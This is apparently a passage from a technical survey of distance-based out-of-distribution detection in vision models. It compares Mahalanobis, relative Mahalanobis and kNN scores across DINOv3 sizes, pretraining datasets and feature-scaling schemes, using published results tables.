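ViT-G beats ViT-B by 11 points, but it is 21 times larger and was trained on five times as many pairs. Seven of those points come from the step from ViT-B to ViT-L, which changes mainly the size. The step from ViT-H to ViT-G nearly triples the size and adds only 0.6 points. Between ViT-L and ViT-H, both the size and the number of pairs change, so the remaining 3.5 points could come from either or both.

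### Three sizes of DINOv3

Barkley and colleagues ran the clearest test of how model size affects a distance score. They froze the small, base and large versions of DINOv3, which have roughly 20, 90 and 300 million parameters, and compared label-free MD with their own diffusion-based detector, ReSCOPED. The table gives AUROC in percent. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes.

| Familiar set / outliers | Detector | Small | Base | Large |
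|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | MD | 86.4 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | ReSCOPED | 86.4 | 91.9 | 96.9 |
| ImageNet-200 / SSB-hard | MD | 71.4 | 79.5 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet-200 / SSB-hard | ReSCOPED | 61.7 | 82.9 | 85.5 |
| ImageNet-200 / NINCO | MD | 70.0 | 80.0 | 90.8 |
| ImageNet-200 / NINCO | ReSCOPED | 61.2 | 83.8 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | MD | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | ReSCOPED | 99.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 |

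On all three near-OOD pairs, both detectors improved with each increase in model size. With MD, the chance that a random familiar image scores as more unfamiliar than a random NINCO outlier fell from 30% to about 9%. The ImageNet-200 results are more informative than those for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where the large model leaves little room for improvement. Plots of the MD scores on the CIFAR pair show that the familiar images became more spread out as the model grew, but the outliers moved away from the center faster.

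The larger model improved detection only for the difficult outliers. On house numbers, MD's AUROC fell by 1.4 points from the small model to the large one, a small drop that still means several times as many ranking errors.

### What the shared training of DINOv3 implies

How much these results say about size depends on how the three models came about. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, first trained one very large network with 6.7 billion parameters, about six times as many as the largest DINOv2 model. Its initial loss was

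$$L=L_{\text{DINO}}+L_{\text{iBOT}}+0.1\,L_{\text{Koleo}}.$$

The first two terms are the self-distillation and hidden-patch losses from DINOv2, and the third spreads the feature vectors of a batch evenly through the space. Training ran for a million steps of 4,096 images each, or about four billion image presentations.

In a long run of this kind, accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but the features of individual patches began to deteriorate after about 200,000 steps. Siméoni and colleagues repaired them in a second phase, with a loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. The repair had little effect on whole-image tasks, so it probably matters little for distance-based detectors, which use one vector for the whole image.

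Finally, they distilled the large network into several smaller ones at once, training each to reproduce the larger network's outputs. This step produced the small, base and large models that Barkley and colleagues tested. All three are labelled with the name of the same collection of 1.7 billion images.

The three models share their training data and the network they imitate, so extra images cannot explain the larger models' advantage. But the experiment measures how well a network of a given size can copy a much larger one. A small network trained on its own might do considerably worse than DINOv3-S, and performance could rise more or less steeply with size among independently trained models.

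It is also unclear how far the improvement would continue, because Barkley and colleagues did not test the 6.7-billion-parameter network itself. Siméoni and colleagues report that the large distilled model performs almost as well as that network on a variety of tasks, which suggests there may be little more to gain.

Larger models also have longer feature vectors, growing from 384 numbers in the small model to 768 and then 1,024, which gives outliers more directions in which to deviate. A larger student may also retain more of what the original network learned about particular classes, including those in the test outliers. Pretraining overlap could therefore still be part of the explanation, even with equal data.

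### Does the choice of detector stop mattering?

Barkley and colleagues also infer from the same results that large models make the relevant structure accessible to simple and complicated detectors alike. Averaged over SSB-hard and NINCO, the difference between MD and ReSCOPED was 9.3 points for the small model, 3.7 for the base model and 0.5 for the large one. In language models, the difference on a sentiment benchmark similarly fell from 17.5 points to 0.2 as Qwen3 grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

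The shrinking difference between MD and ReSCOPED matters in practice for DINOv3, because MD needs no extra network, while ReSCOPED needs a diffusion model of about 8 million parameters. The evidence that the difference shrinks with model size in general is weaker. On ImageNet-200 it did not shrink smoothly, since MD was ahead on the small model and ReSCOPED on the base model. On the CIFAR pair there was no difference to begin with.

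The performance of other large models still depends heavily on the choice of score. CLIP ViT-G has six times as many parameters as DINOv3-L, yet on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 it did 23 points worse with MD than with RMD. This is a different pair of detectors, since RMD uses class labels and ReSCOPED does not, but the gap shows that size alone doesn't make the choice of score unimportant.

### Model size in supervised networks

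*Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the changes in an image's features from layer to layer help detection. As a baseline, it reports ordinary distance scores on the final layer of 42 frozen public models. Several of the model families come in three sizes, so the baseline results allow more size comparisons.

The table shows AUROC for the small, base and large versions of each family (the smallest ConvNeXt is called "tiny"). Mahalanobis++ is MD applied to feature vectors scaled to length one. The figures are averages over five outlier sets when ImageNet-1K is the familiar set, and over six when CIFAR-100 is. Both averages include near and far outliers.

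| Family and training data | Score | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-21k then 1K | Mahalanobis++ | 91.6, 92.7, 94.1 | 91.0, 96.2, 96.3 |
| ViT, ImageNet-21k then 1K | kNN | 86.9, 87.8, 89.7 | 89.0, 94.0, 95.5 |
| DeiT3, ImageNet-1K only | Mahalanobis++ | 86.5, 87.7, 88.8 | 83.7, 85.2, 85.3 |
| DeiT3, ImageNet-1K only | kNN | 81.4, 82.5, 84.0 | 83.5, 81.9, 78.1 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | Mahalanobis++ | 88.9, 89.0, 89.0 | 76.9, 80.5, 84.6 |
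| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | kNN | 83.0, 85.7, 86.2 | 80.9, 85.3, 86.6 |

Larger models usually do better here too, without distillation from a common source. But the gains are mostly smaller than DINOv3's, and sometimes absent. The largest ConvNeXt does no better than the smallest on ImageNet-1K with Mahalanobis++, although it does almost eight points better on CIFAR-100.

DeiT3 is the exception. On CIFAR-100, its kNN result gets worse with every increase in size, while its RMD result improves from 85.1% to 89.8%. The gap between them grows from under 2 points in the small model to almost 12 in the large one, the opposite of what Barkley and colleagues found. The gap may widen because a larger network trained only on ImageNet-1K labels fits those thousand classes more tightly and becomes less suitable for others, but nobody has tested this.

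### One architecture, four pretraining sets

To test the effect of pretraining data, Adaloglou and colleagues kept the network fixed and compared versions of ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet (1.28 million images), ImageNet-21k (14 million), OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs and LAION's two billion pairs. They scored the frozen features with 1-NN and tested on the two CIFAR pairs to see how well the features transfer to a new familiar set.

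More pretraining data did not reliably improve detection, and no ranking by amount of data fits both pairs. Adaloglou and colleagues' explanation is that ViT-B is too small for two billion image-text pairs, which matches a limit that earlier work on CLIP had found for classification. If so, data and model size have to grow together, but testing this properly would require training several sizes of network on each of the four sets.

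The comparison also changes much more than the number of images. ImageNet-21k has 11 times as many images as ImageNet, but also 21 times as many classes. The step to OpenAI's pairs replaces human labels with captions and classification with a contrastive objective. Only the last step, from OpenAI's 400 million pairs to LAION's two billion, keeps the objective the same, but the two organizations collected their pairs separately.

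The training objective has its own effect, since DINO outperformed a supervised network of the same size trained on the same ImageNet images.

### Three generations of DINO at one size

Barkley and colleagues provide a second comparison at a fixed model size, using the base models of DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3. All three use self-distillation without labels, but the number of pretraining images grows more than a thousandfold across the generations. CIFAR-10 is the familiar set throughout.

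| Backbone | Pretraining images | CIFAR-100, MD | CIFAR-100, ReSCOPED | SVHN, MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.28 million | 89.5% | 81.9% | 76.1% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 95.2% | 89.4% | 82.9% |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion | 92.3% | 91.9% | 99.0% |

DINOv2 improves on DINO in every column. DINOv3 does worse than DINOv2 on the near-OOD pair with MD but better with ReSCOPED, and it does far better on house numbers. The generations also differ in their losses and in the size of the network that the base model is distilled from (1.1 billion parameters for DINOv2 and 6.7 billion for DINOv3), so even the consistent improvement from DINO to DINOv2 isn't due to data alone.

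De la Jara and colleagues found the same reversal on a larger benchmark. With ImageNet-1K as the familiar set, the base DINOv2 averaged 91.3% with Mahalanobis++ and 89.3% with RMD, while the base DINOv3 averaged 85.6% and 86.8% despite its newer recipe and twelve times as many pretraining images. Model size could even matter more than the amount of data. The original base DINO, pretrained on 1.28 million images, beat the small DINOv3 by three points on the CIFAR pair with MD.

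### Adding ImageNet-21k to supervised training

Pairs of supervised models provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison of pretraining data. De la Jara and colleagues tested two versions of each of five architectures, one trained only on ImageNet-1K and the other trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1K, both using human labels. They do not discuss these pairs. The table gives AUROC with Mahalanobis++, first without and then with ImageNet-21k.

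| Architecture | ImageNet-1K as familiar set | CIFAR-100 as familiar set |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 87.6% → 92.7% | 82.8% → 96.2% |
| DeiT3-B | 87.7% → 91.2% | 85.2% → 91.2% |
| Swin V2-B | 90.1% → 92.4% | 82.6% → 93.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89.0% → 93.4% | 80.5% → 93.6% |
| ConvNeXt V2-B | 90.0% → 93.6% | 82.5% → 93.1% |

Every pair improves, by an average of 4 points with ImageNet-1K as the familiar set and 11 points with CIFAR-100. Every pair also improves with kNN and with RMD, although RMD's gains on CIFAR-100 are mostly only 2 or 3 points. These results agree with Bitterwolf and colleagues' findings on NINCO and extend them to CIFAR-100, which is not part of ImageNet.

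For these models, pretraining data mattered more than model size. The base versions of DeiT3 and ConvNeXt with ImageNet-21k pretraining each beat their large counterpart without it, on both familiar sets and with all three scores. On CIFAR-100 with Mahalanobis++, the base ConvNeXt leads the large one by nine points.

However, the pretraining datasets differ in more than size. ImageNet-21k has more images, but it also has more classes and finer labels, and it contains every class in SSB-hard, one of the five outlier sets for ImageNet-1K. The training recipes may differ as well. De la Jara and colleagues caution that their models vary in pretraining, scale and optimization, and that comparisons between families are not causal tests.

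### Amount of data against source of data

CLIP models can be compared with the training objective held fixed. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) examined models trained on OpenAI's and LAION's image-text pairs, detecting outliers with text prompts rather than distances. Among models with the same ImageNet accuracy, those trained on OpenAI's data did better on three of five outlier sets. A later study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), concluded that the source of the training data affects CLIP's detection more than the quantity does, and found the same pattern on NINCO.

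This is evidence against a simple rule that more images are better. But models matched on accuracy can differ in size, since a LAION model may need more parameters or more image-text pairs to reach the accuracy of an OpenAI model. The finding also concerns the similarity between images and class names, which can behave quite differently from a distance between images.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared 54 models using MSP and found that detection generally improved with ImageNet accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, results on the ImageNet-OOD dataset became more scattered, and the choice of pretraining data mattered more. The best ViT and ConvNeXt models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which includes the ImageNet-OOD images.

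### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied only the amount of pretraining data and measured distance-based detection. Janiak and colleagues noted that no one had systematically documented how architecture, pretraining data and fine-tuning affect Mahalanobis detectors. Their survey compares existing public models, so it cannot isolate the effect of the amount of pretraining data.

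A suitable experiment would take nested random samples of, say, 10 million, 100 million and one billion images from a single collection, train the same network on each with the same objective, and then apply several distance scores. Training every network for the same number of steps would repeat the small sample many more times, while training for the same number of passes would give the large sample far more computation. Running the experiment both ways would show whether the repetition or the computation matters. Repeating it at several network sizes would test the claim that ViT-B is too small for two billion pairs.

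While developing DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues trained the same kind of network, with the same method and for 200,000 steps, on four different selections of images. Nearest-neighbor accuracy on ImageNet was 80.1% after training on uncurated images from a pool of 17 billion, and 84.6% after training on the curated mixture that they finally chose. On the species photographs of iNaturalist, which require much finer distinctions, a linear classifier's accuracy was 70.1% with the uncurated images and 87.0% with the curated mixture.

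The evaluations covered classification and image retrieval but not outlier detection. The experiment changed which images the network learned from but did not really vary the amount of data. At the batch size of the main run, 200,000 steps amount to about 800 million image presentations, which is a small fraction of the uncurated pool and about half the number of images in the main curated collection. Changing the selection of images alone altered the network's features considerably.

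## Why the same distance score works on one model and fails on another

Changing the network can nearly double a distance score's errors even when the training labels stay the same. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) applied MD to two ImageNet-1K classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a Swin V2-B and a ViT-B. The Swin V2-B is more accurate (87.1% against 84.5%), but its FPR95 on NINCO was much higher (58.2% against 31.3%). Several groups have looked for the cause in how each network arranges the familiar images in feature space, which they can measure without outliers.

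### Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions

The covariance matrix in MD has a set of perpendicular directions $u_1,\dots,u_d$, its eigenvectors. The familiar images have variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $u_i$, and the usual ordering runs from the largest variance to the smallest. For a vector $z$ whose nearest class mean is $\mu_c$,

$$\mathrm{MD}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\big(u_i^\top(z-\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

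Because of the division by $\lambda_i$, a tiny deviation can outweigh a large one, as in this invented example with three directions:

| Direction | Variance | Deviation from the class mean | Squared deviation | Contribution to MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 9 |

Direction 3 accounts for less than 1% of the ordinary squared distance but 82% of MD. If outliers differ from familiar images in that direction, MD can detect them, while a kNN score, which uses ordinary distance, barely changes. If direction 3 contains only noise, that noise masks any useful signal that the other two directions contribute to MD.

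To see which directions matter in practice, Janiak and colleagues recomputed the score from only the $K$ directions with the most variance, then from only the $K$ with the least, and measured FPR95 each time. Some models came close to their best result with a small $K$, while others needed most of the directions. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k did best mainly with low-variance directions. Ren and colleagues had found the opposite on a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-100, so no fixed choice of directions would suit both networks. On the convolutional network, keeping just the 76 directions with the most variance raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 75.0% to 79.7%, and dropping the top directions lowered it.

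A wide average gap between outliers and familiar images also doesn't guarantee good detection. In Janiak and colleagues' plots, a BEiT v2 fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K had a wider gap in many directions than one fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, but it was no better at detection. The scores of familiar images can vary so much that they overlap with those of outliers even when the means are far apart.

To trace this variation, Janiak and colleagues split the score into two factors. With $\delta=z-\mu_c$, and $p_i$ for the share of the squared deviation that lies along direction $i$,

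$$\mathrm{MD}(z)=\lVert\delta\rVert^2\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

In the invented example, a deviation of length 1 scores about 0.11 along direction 1 and 100 along direction 3. Two familiar images at the same ordinary distance from their class mean can therefore receive very different scores. When Janiak and colleagues rotated the deviations at random, the spread of the second factor changed greatly, but the spread of the first did not. This result follows from the formula, so it checks the arithmetic but is not independent evidence.

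### Feature vectors of unequal length

Müller and Hein traced the failure on Swin V2-B to the lengths of its feature vectors. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all vectors have about the same length. With 1,000 directions, each with mean zero and variance 1, the typical length is 31.6 and the standard deviation is only about 0.7. They drew random vectors from the Gaussians that MD had fitted to Swin V2-B's features, and the lengths hardly varied within a class. The lengths of the real feature vectors varied far more, both within and between classes.

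Unequal vector lengths distort the score because all classes share one covariance matrix. Suppose class A has vectors of length 10 with a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and class B, equally large, has vectors of length 20 with a standard deviation of 2. The shared variance is the average of 1 and 4, or 2.5. An outlier 4 units from the mean of A is four of A's standard deviations away, but it scores only 16/2.5 = 6.4. A familiar image 4 units from the mean of B is only two of B's standard deviations away, yet it gets the same score. Dividing every vector by its length first gives both classes a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the scores become roughly 16 for the outlier and 4 for the familiar image.

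On Swin V2-B, short vectors received low scores whether or not the image was familiar, so MD accepted many outliers with short vectors. Lengthening the outliers' vectors made detection easier, and shortening them made it harder.

Mahalanobis++ therefore scales every vector to length one before estimating the means and the covariance. Müller and Hein measured how much the variance of individual classes differs from the shared variance, averaged over directions. Scaling reduced this mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12 for Swin V2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3-B. The mismatch for the ViT-B from the opening comparison was already 0.05 and did not change.

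Across 44 public ImageNet-1K classifiers, average FPR95 over five outlier sets fell from 42.5% with MD to 34.9% with Mahalanobis++. On NINCO alone, it fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. Swin V2-B improved from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, matching the ViT-B's figure with plain MD. The most extreme case was a ResNet-50 trained with the supervised contrastive loss, whose average fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. That loss compares only the directions of vectors, so training probably did little to keep their lengths uniform.

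Scaling made MD worse on three of the 44 models. One was an ordinary ResNet-50. The other two were the base and large versions of a ViT trained with "augreg", a carefully chosen recipe of data augmentation and regularization. Average FPR95 for the base version, the ViT-B above, rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. Its vector lengths already varied about as much as a Gaussian would predict, so scaling had little to correct and may have discarded useful information.

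Scaling also improved RMD on 39 of the 44 models, but by less than it improved MD: RMD's average went from 41.8% to 38.9%. MD and RMD were nearly tied before scaling, but scaled MD (Mahalanobis++) was four points better than scaled RMD. Unequal lengths therefore account for much of MD's apparent weakness on these fine-tuned classifiers.

### Choosing the scaling from familiar images alone

Janiak and colleagues treat scaling to length one as a single setting of a more general transformation:

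$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}.$$

Dividing a feature vector $z$ by $\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}$ keeps its direction and changes its length from $\lVert z\rVert$ to $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ gives ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++. With $\beta=0.5$, vectors of length 4 and 16 become vectors of length 2 and 4, so the difference shrinks but doesn't disappear. With $\beta=-1$, the lengths become 16 and 256, so the difference grows. The best value of $\beta$ varied widely between models and between outlier sets, and was sometimes negative.

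In practice nobody knows the outliers in advance, so Janiak and colleagues looked for a way to choose $\beta$ from two properties of the familiar images. One is local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how many directions the data occupy in the neighborhood of a point. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them takes in twice as many neighbors. On a plane it takes in four times as many, and in $m$ dimensions $2^m$ times. With $r_j$ for the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbor, the estimate at a point is

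$$m=-\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}.$$

They used $k=50$ and averaged over the dataset. The other property is how quickly the variance within classes declines from one direction to the next. They sorted the variances from largest to smallest and fitted a straight line to their logarithms,

$$\log\lambda_i\approx a+s\,i.$$

A steep slope means that the variation within classes is concentrated in relatively few directions.

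Across models, a lower product $m\lvert s\rvert$ went with a lower FPR95 for MD, label-free MD and RMD. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the two properties compensate for each other. Detection needs very concentrated classes when familiar images occupy few local directions, but it tolerates looser classes when they occupy more, because outliers then have more ways to deviate. This could explain a trade-off, but not why a lower product should be better.

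To choose $\beta$, Janiak and colleagues computed the product at 17 values from −2 to 2. Excluding the two ends of the range, they picked the value at which the product differed most from the average of the ends. This is usually a peak and occasionally a trough, so the rule tends to choose the $\beta$ with the highest product within a model, although lower products were better across models. They acknowledge that a relation found across models need not hold within a single model.

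They also fitted a fuller formula for how the variability of familiar images' scores changes with $\beta$. Its median rank correlation with the actual variability was only 0.54, and the correlation differed greatly between models. The rule is best treated as empirical.

The recipe does help somewhat. The table gives average FPR95 over five outlier sets for 12 transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

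| Score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% |
| kNN | 40.1% |
| MD | 37.2% |
| MD, vectors scaled to length one | 36.0% |
| MD, chosen $\beta$ | 35.3% |
| RMD | 37.2% |
| RMD, chosen $\beta$ | 35.8% |

Choosing $\beta$ improves MD by about two points on average, and scaling to length one gives more than half of that gain. The main advantage of choosing $\beta$ is that it can avoid the worse results that scaling to length one gives on some models. For a ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k, scaling to length one raised FPR95 from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the chosen $\beta$ kept it at 25.3%. For a CLIP model with additional training on 12,000 ImageNet classes, the chosen $\beta$ lowered it from 33.5% to 26.4%.

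Over a wider set of 21 models, the chosen $\beta$ was only 0.4 points better than scaling features to length one (37.2% against 37.6%). On a large EVA-02, one of the nine additional models, the chosen $\beta$ raised MD's FPR95 from 37.0% to 40.2%. In their ICML 2026 summary, Janiak and colleagues emphasize that the method needs neither retraining nor outlier examples, so it is easy to try.

### Why RMD rescues many frozen models

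Changing the lengths cannot remove variation unrelated to the familiar classes. Backbones not fine-tuned on those classes tend to have a lot of this variation, and RMD greatly improves detection with most of them. The table gives Janiak and colleagues' average FPR95 for five models that were not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

| Backbone | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21k labels | 53.2% | 39.8% |
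| EVA-02, then ImageNet-21k labels | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| BEiT v2, then ImageNet-21k labels | 43.6% | 33.1% |
| EVA-02 | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| DINOv2 | 33.8% | 41.4% |

Ren and colleagues' simulation shows how irrelevant variation makes MD less accurate. They generated vectors with 1,024 independent directions and made two familiar classes that differ only in the first, with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The outliers had means of −3 and 3 in that direction, eight standard deviations from the nearest class, which adds about 64 to their squared distance. But random variation across all the directions gives familiar vectors a squared distance of about 1,024, with a standard deviation of 45, so the two groups' scores overlap. MD's AUROC was 83.1%.

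Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) cancels the contributions of the 1,023 directions that the classes share, so only the first direction affects the score. Familiar vectors then score about 0 on average and outliers about 56, and RMD separated the two groups perfectly.

Real features behave similarly. Ren and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to detect customer requests that a dialogue system was not built to handle. With BERT frozen, replacing MD with RMD raised AUROC from 75.5% to 92.0%. After fine-tuning on the familiar requests, MD reached 97.9% and RMD 97.6%, which fits the idea that fine-tuning had already suppressed the irrelevant variation.

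The cancellation hurts detection when the shared directions contain information about outliers. That may be why DINOv2 gets worse with RMD, though nobody has shown that this is the cause. Janiak and colleagues found that RMD's performance is most closely related to the variation within classes, while label-free MD's performance is most closely related to the overall shape of the familiar data.

### What training on class labels can remove

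Fine-tuning can also remove variation that a detector needs. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied familiar sets whose images all come from one visual domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. The slides share a general look, which therefore cannot help a network predict the type of tissue. Representing that look does not reduce the classification loss, and weight decay discourages features that do not reduce the loss. The network's features for a satellite photograph and a slide may then be too similar for a detector to tell them apart.

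They measured how far the features shrink with effective rank. If $q_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total variance, the effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\Big),$$

which equals 5 if the variance is divided evenly among five directions and is zero elsewhere. They trained a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 feature directions, on each of eight datasets, holding back roughly a third of the classes as near-OOD inputs. Five of the eight show the range:

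| Familiar images | Training classes | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 |
| Satellite photographs | 7 | 8.1 |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 |
| Waste items | 6 | 79.0 |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 |

On six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes. The exceptions were the datasets of waste items and rocks, whose images vary greatly within each class.

Their theorem concerns kNN with ordinary distances. It assumes that both familiar images and outliers have little squared length outside the directions that separate the classes, at most $\tau^2$ on average. It also assumes that within those directions the outliers differ from familiar images by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The distributions of their kNN scores must then be close:

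$$W_1(S_{\text{ID}},S_{\text{OOD}})\le L\,\varepsilon+4L\,\tau^2,\qquad L\le 1.$$

Here $W_1$ is the average amount the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The first step of the proof gives an error proportional to $\tau$, which is larger than $\tau^2$ when $\tau$ is small, so the printed bound looks too strong. In any case, the conclusion is close to the assumptions, because no distance can separate outliers from familiar images if they land in almost exactly the same place. The more important question is whether real networks meet these conditions.

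For MD, which magnifies low-variance directions, Yang and colleagues argue separately that the neglected directions can contribute only about $\tau^2/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a small constant added in practice to each variance before inverting. With $\tau^2=0.01$, that is 0.1 if $\kappa=0.1$ but 100 if $\kappa=0.0001$, so the argument works only when $\kappa$ is large enough.

Their measurements suggest that some signal remains after collapse. In 28 of 30 data splits across the six datasets with strong collapse, outliers had more squared length outside the class directions than familiar images did. MD also did better than kNN on far-OOD inputs, as one would expect if MD recovers part of this signal.

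The table gives Yang and colleagues' average FPR95 with MD. They use the reverse convention, so each figure is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

| Backbone | Far-OOD (other domains) | Near-OOD (held-back classes) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 32.0% | 80.8% |
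| ResNet-50, guided by DINOv2 | 13.9% | 59.1% |

Comparing frozen and fine-tuned DINOv2 gives the best evidence for the theory, because the architecture and the score stay the same. Fine-tuning on the familiar classes made far-OOD errors about twenty times as common. It also reduced near-OOD errors by 13 points, so the class labels added distinctions that the frozen features did not emphasize.

In the last row, a ResNet-50 learned to classify and also to predict part of DINOv2's features. Yang and colleagues removed the directions of DINOv2's feature space that separate the familiar classes, trained an extra output layer to predict the remainder, and discarded that layer afterward. Errors fell on both kinds of outliers, and effective rank rose on seven of the eight datasets. But the higher rank may not have caused the drop in errors, because the network also learned from DINOv2, which was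 pretrained on 142 million images.

Collapse also poorly predicts which datasets are difficult. With MD on the fine-tuned DINOv2, the far-OOD error was 0.06% for colon tissue and 60% for rocks, even though the ResNet-50's features had collapsed on colon tissue and not on rocks. Dataset size may matter more, since the rock dataset has only 1,245 training images, compared with 46,650 for colon tissue.

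Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested compactness more directly by adding CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each feature vector toward its class mean. In a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the penalty improved classification but lowered the average AUROC for detecting outliers (house numbers, 50 CIFAR-100 classes and random noise) from 94.8% to 93.7%.

This is weak evidence about distance scores because the difference is only about a point and the final score came from a small network that combined MD with two other measures. Ray trained that network on other house-number images as examples of outliers. Label smoothing and CIDER also make classes more compact, and both had improved detection in earlier experiments. CIDER also pushes the classes apart, so compactness may help if it leaves enough room between classes for outliers.

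### Features that record too much

Labels can remove too much information from features, but Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) argue in *No Free Lunch* that features can also be too rich. In their model, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with variance 1 in each of $d$ directions, and outliers follow the same distribution shifted by $\Delta$ in one direction. The detector flags inputs that are improbable under the familiar Gaussian, which amounts to thresholding $\lVert x\rVert^2$. They prove that the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ as $d$ grows.

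The reason is the same as in Ren and colleagues' simulation. A shift of $\Delta$ standard deviations adds $\Delta^2$ to the score, while the standard deviation of familiar scores is $\sqrt{2d}$, which grows with the number of directions $d$. If the shift is four standard deviations and the threshold flags 5% of familiar inputs, the detector catches about 98% of outliers with one direction, 29% with 100 and 10% with 1,000. Mahalanobis distance has the same problem because dividing by the variances gives every direction a variance of 1.

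To test this on real images, Reiss and colleagues treated images with one value of an attribute, such as a particular facial expression, as familiar and images with other values as outliers. They compared kNN with a linear classifier on the same features. Unlike kNN, the classifier was trained on examples of the outliers, so its result indicates how much relevant information the features contain. The table gives AUROC for DINO features.

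| Attribute that distinguishes the outliers | kNN | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Camera elevation above a car | 77.4% | 83.7% |
| Identity of a face | 100% | 100% |
| Facial expression | 60.0% | 89.2% |
| Beard style | 60.6% | 94.2% |

The features contain a lot of information about beards and expressions, but kNN hardly detects it among the other differences between faces. kNN does much better when the outlier is a different car model or person, which is closer to the usual benchmark task of detecting new classes.

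Fine-tuning on labels can help or hurt kNN, depending on whether the labels describe the attribute that makes an image unfamiliar. In a harder version of the test, with several identities in the familiar set, kNN on an ImageNet-pretrained network detected new identities with an AUROC of 97.5%. This rose to 99.9% after fine-tuning on identity labels but fell to 72.8% after fine-tuning on head angle. The linear classifier still scored 100% on the features trained on head angle, so those features still contained information about identity, but it contributed too little to the distance for kNN to detect new identities reliably.

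A follow-up, *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023), concludes that no single foundation model's features can suit every anomaly detection task. That seems right for a detector with no information about which differences matter. The mathematical model keeps the outlier's shift fixed while adding directions, so it doesn't show that larger backbones must become worse at detecting new classes. If richer features make outliers deviate in more directions at once, $\Delta^2$ grows too, and detection improves whenever $\Delta^2$ grows faster than $\sqrt d$. The larger DINOv3 models had longer feature vectors and detected near-OOD inputs better. Class labels also provide some information about which differences matter, as RMD shows. Reiss and colleagues expect their principle to hold for more complex distributions too, but leave that question for later work.

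### Does the choice of score stop mattering in strong models?

Barkley and colleagues suggest that it does, because the difference between MD and their own detector nearly vanished on the largest DINOv3 they tested. Müller and Hein's results allow a broader check. The table gives FPR95 on NINCO for five families of ImageNet-1K classifiers, from the smallest model to the largest. CLIP was also trained on 12,000 ImageNet classes, and the other families on ImageNet-21k.

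| Family | kNN | MD | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 (tiny, base, large) | 54.1, 40.9, 38.7 | 40.9, 30.3, 34.6 | 32.8, 22.4, 18.4 |
| Swin V2 (base, large) | 57.2, 55.1 | 58.2, 57.8 | 31.3, 28.3 |
| DeiT3 (small, base, large) | 62.9, 52.6, 43.8 | 62.4, 52.5, 42.0 | 50.8, 38.8, 33.9 |
| CLIP (base, large, huge) | 49.4, 39.5, 41.7 | 57.2, 35.3, 33.5 | 35.8, 25.4, 23.7 |
| ViT, augreg (tiny, small, base, large) | 81.7, 70.9, 67.7, 68.6 | 61.6, 44.8, 31.3, 24.2 | 63.2, 44.6, 35.7, 28.9 |

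The gap between MD and Mahalanobis++ shrinks as CLIP models get larger, but for ConvNeXt V2 it doubles from the base model to the large one. For the augreg ViTs, the gap between kNN and MD grows from 20 points to 44. Even on the most accurate of the 44 models, a large EVA-02 with 90.1% accuracy, FPR95 ranges from 18.6% with Mahalanobis++ to 30.3% with kNN.

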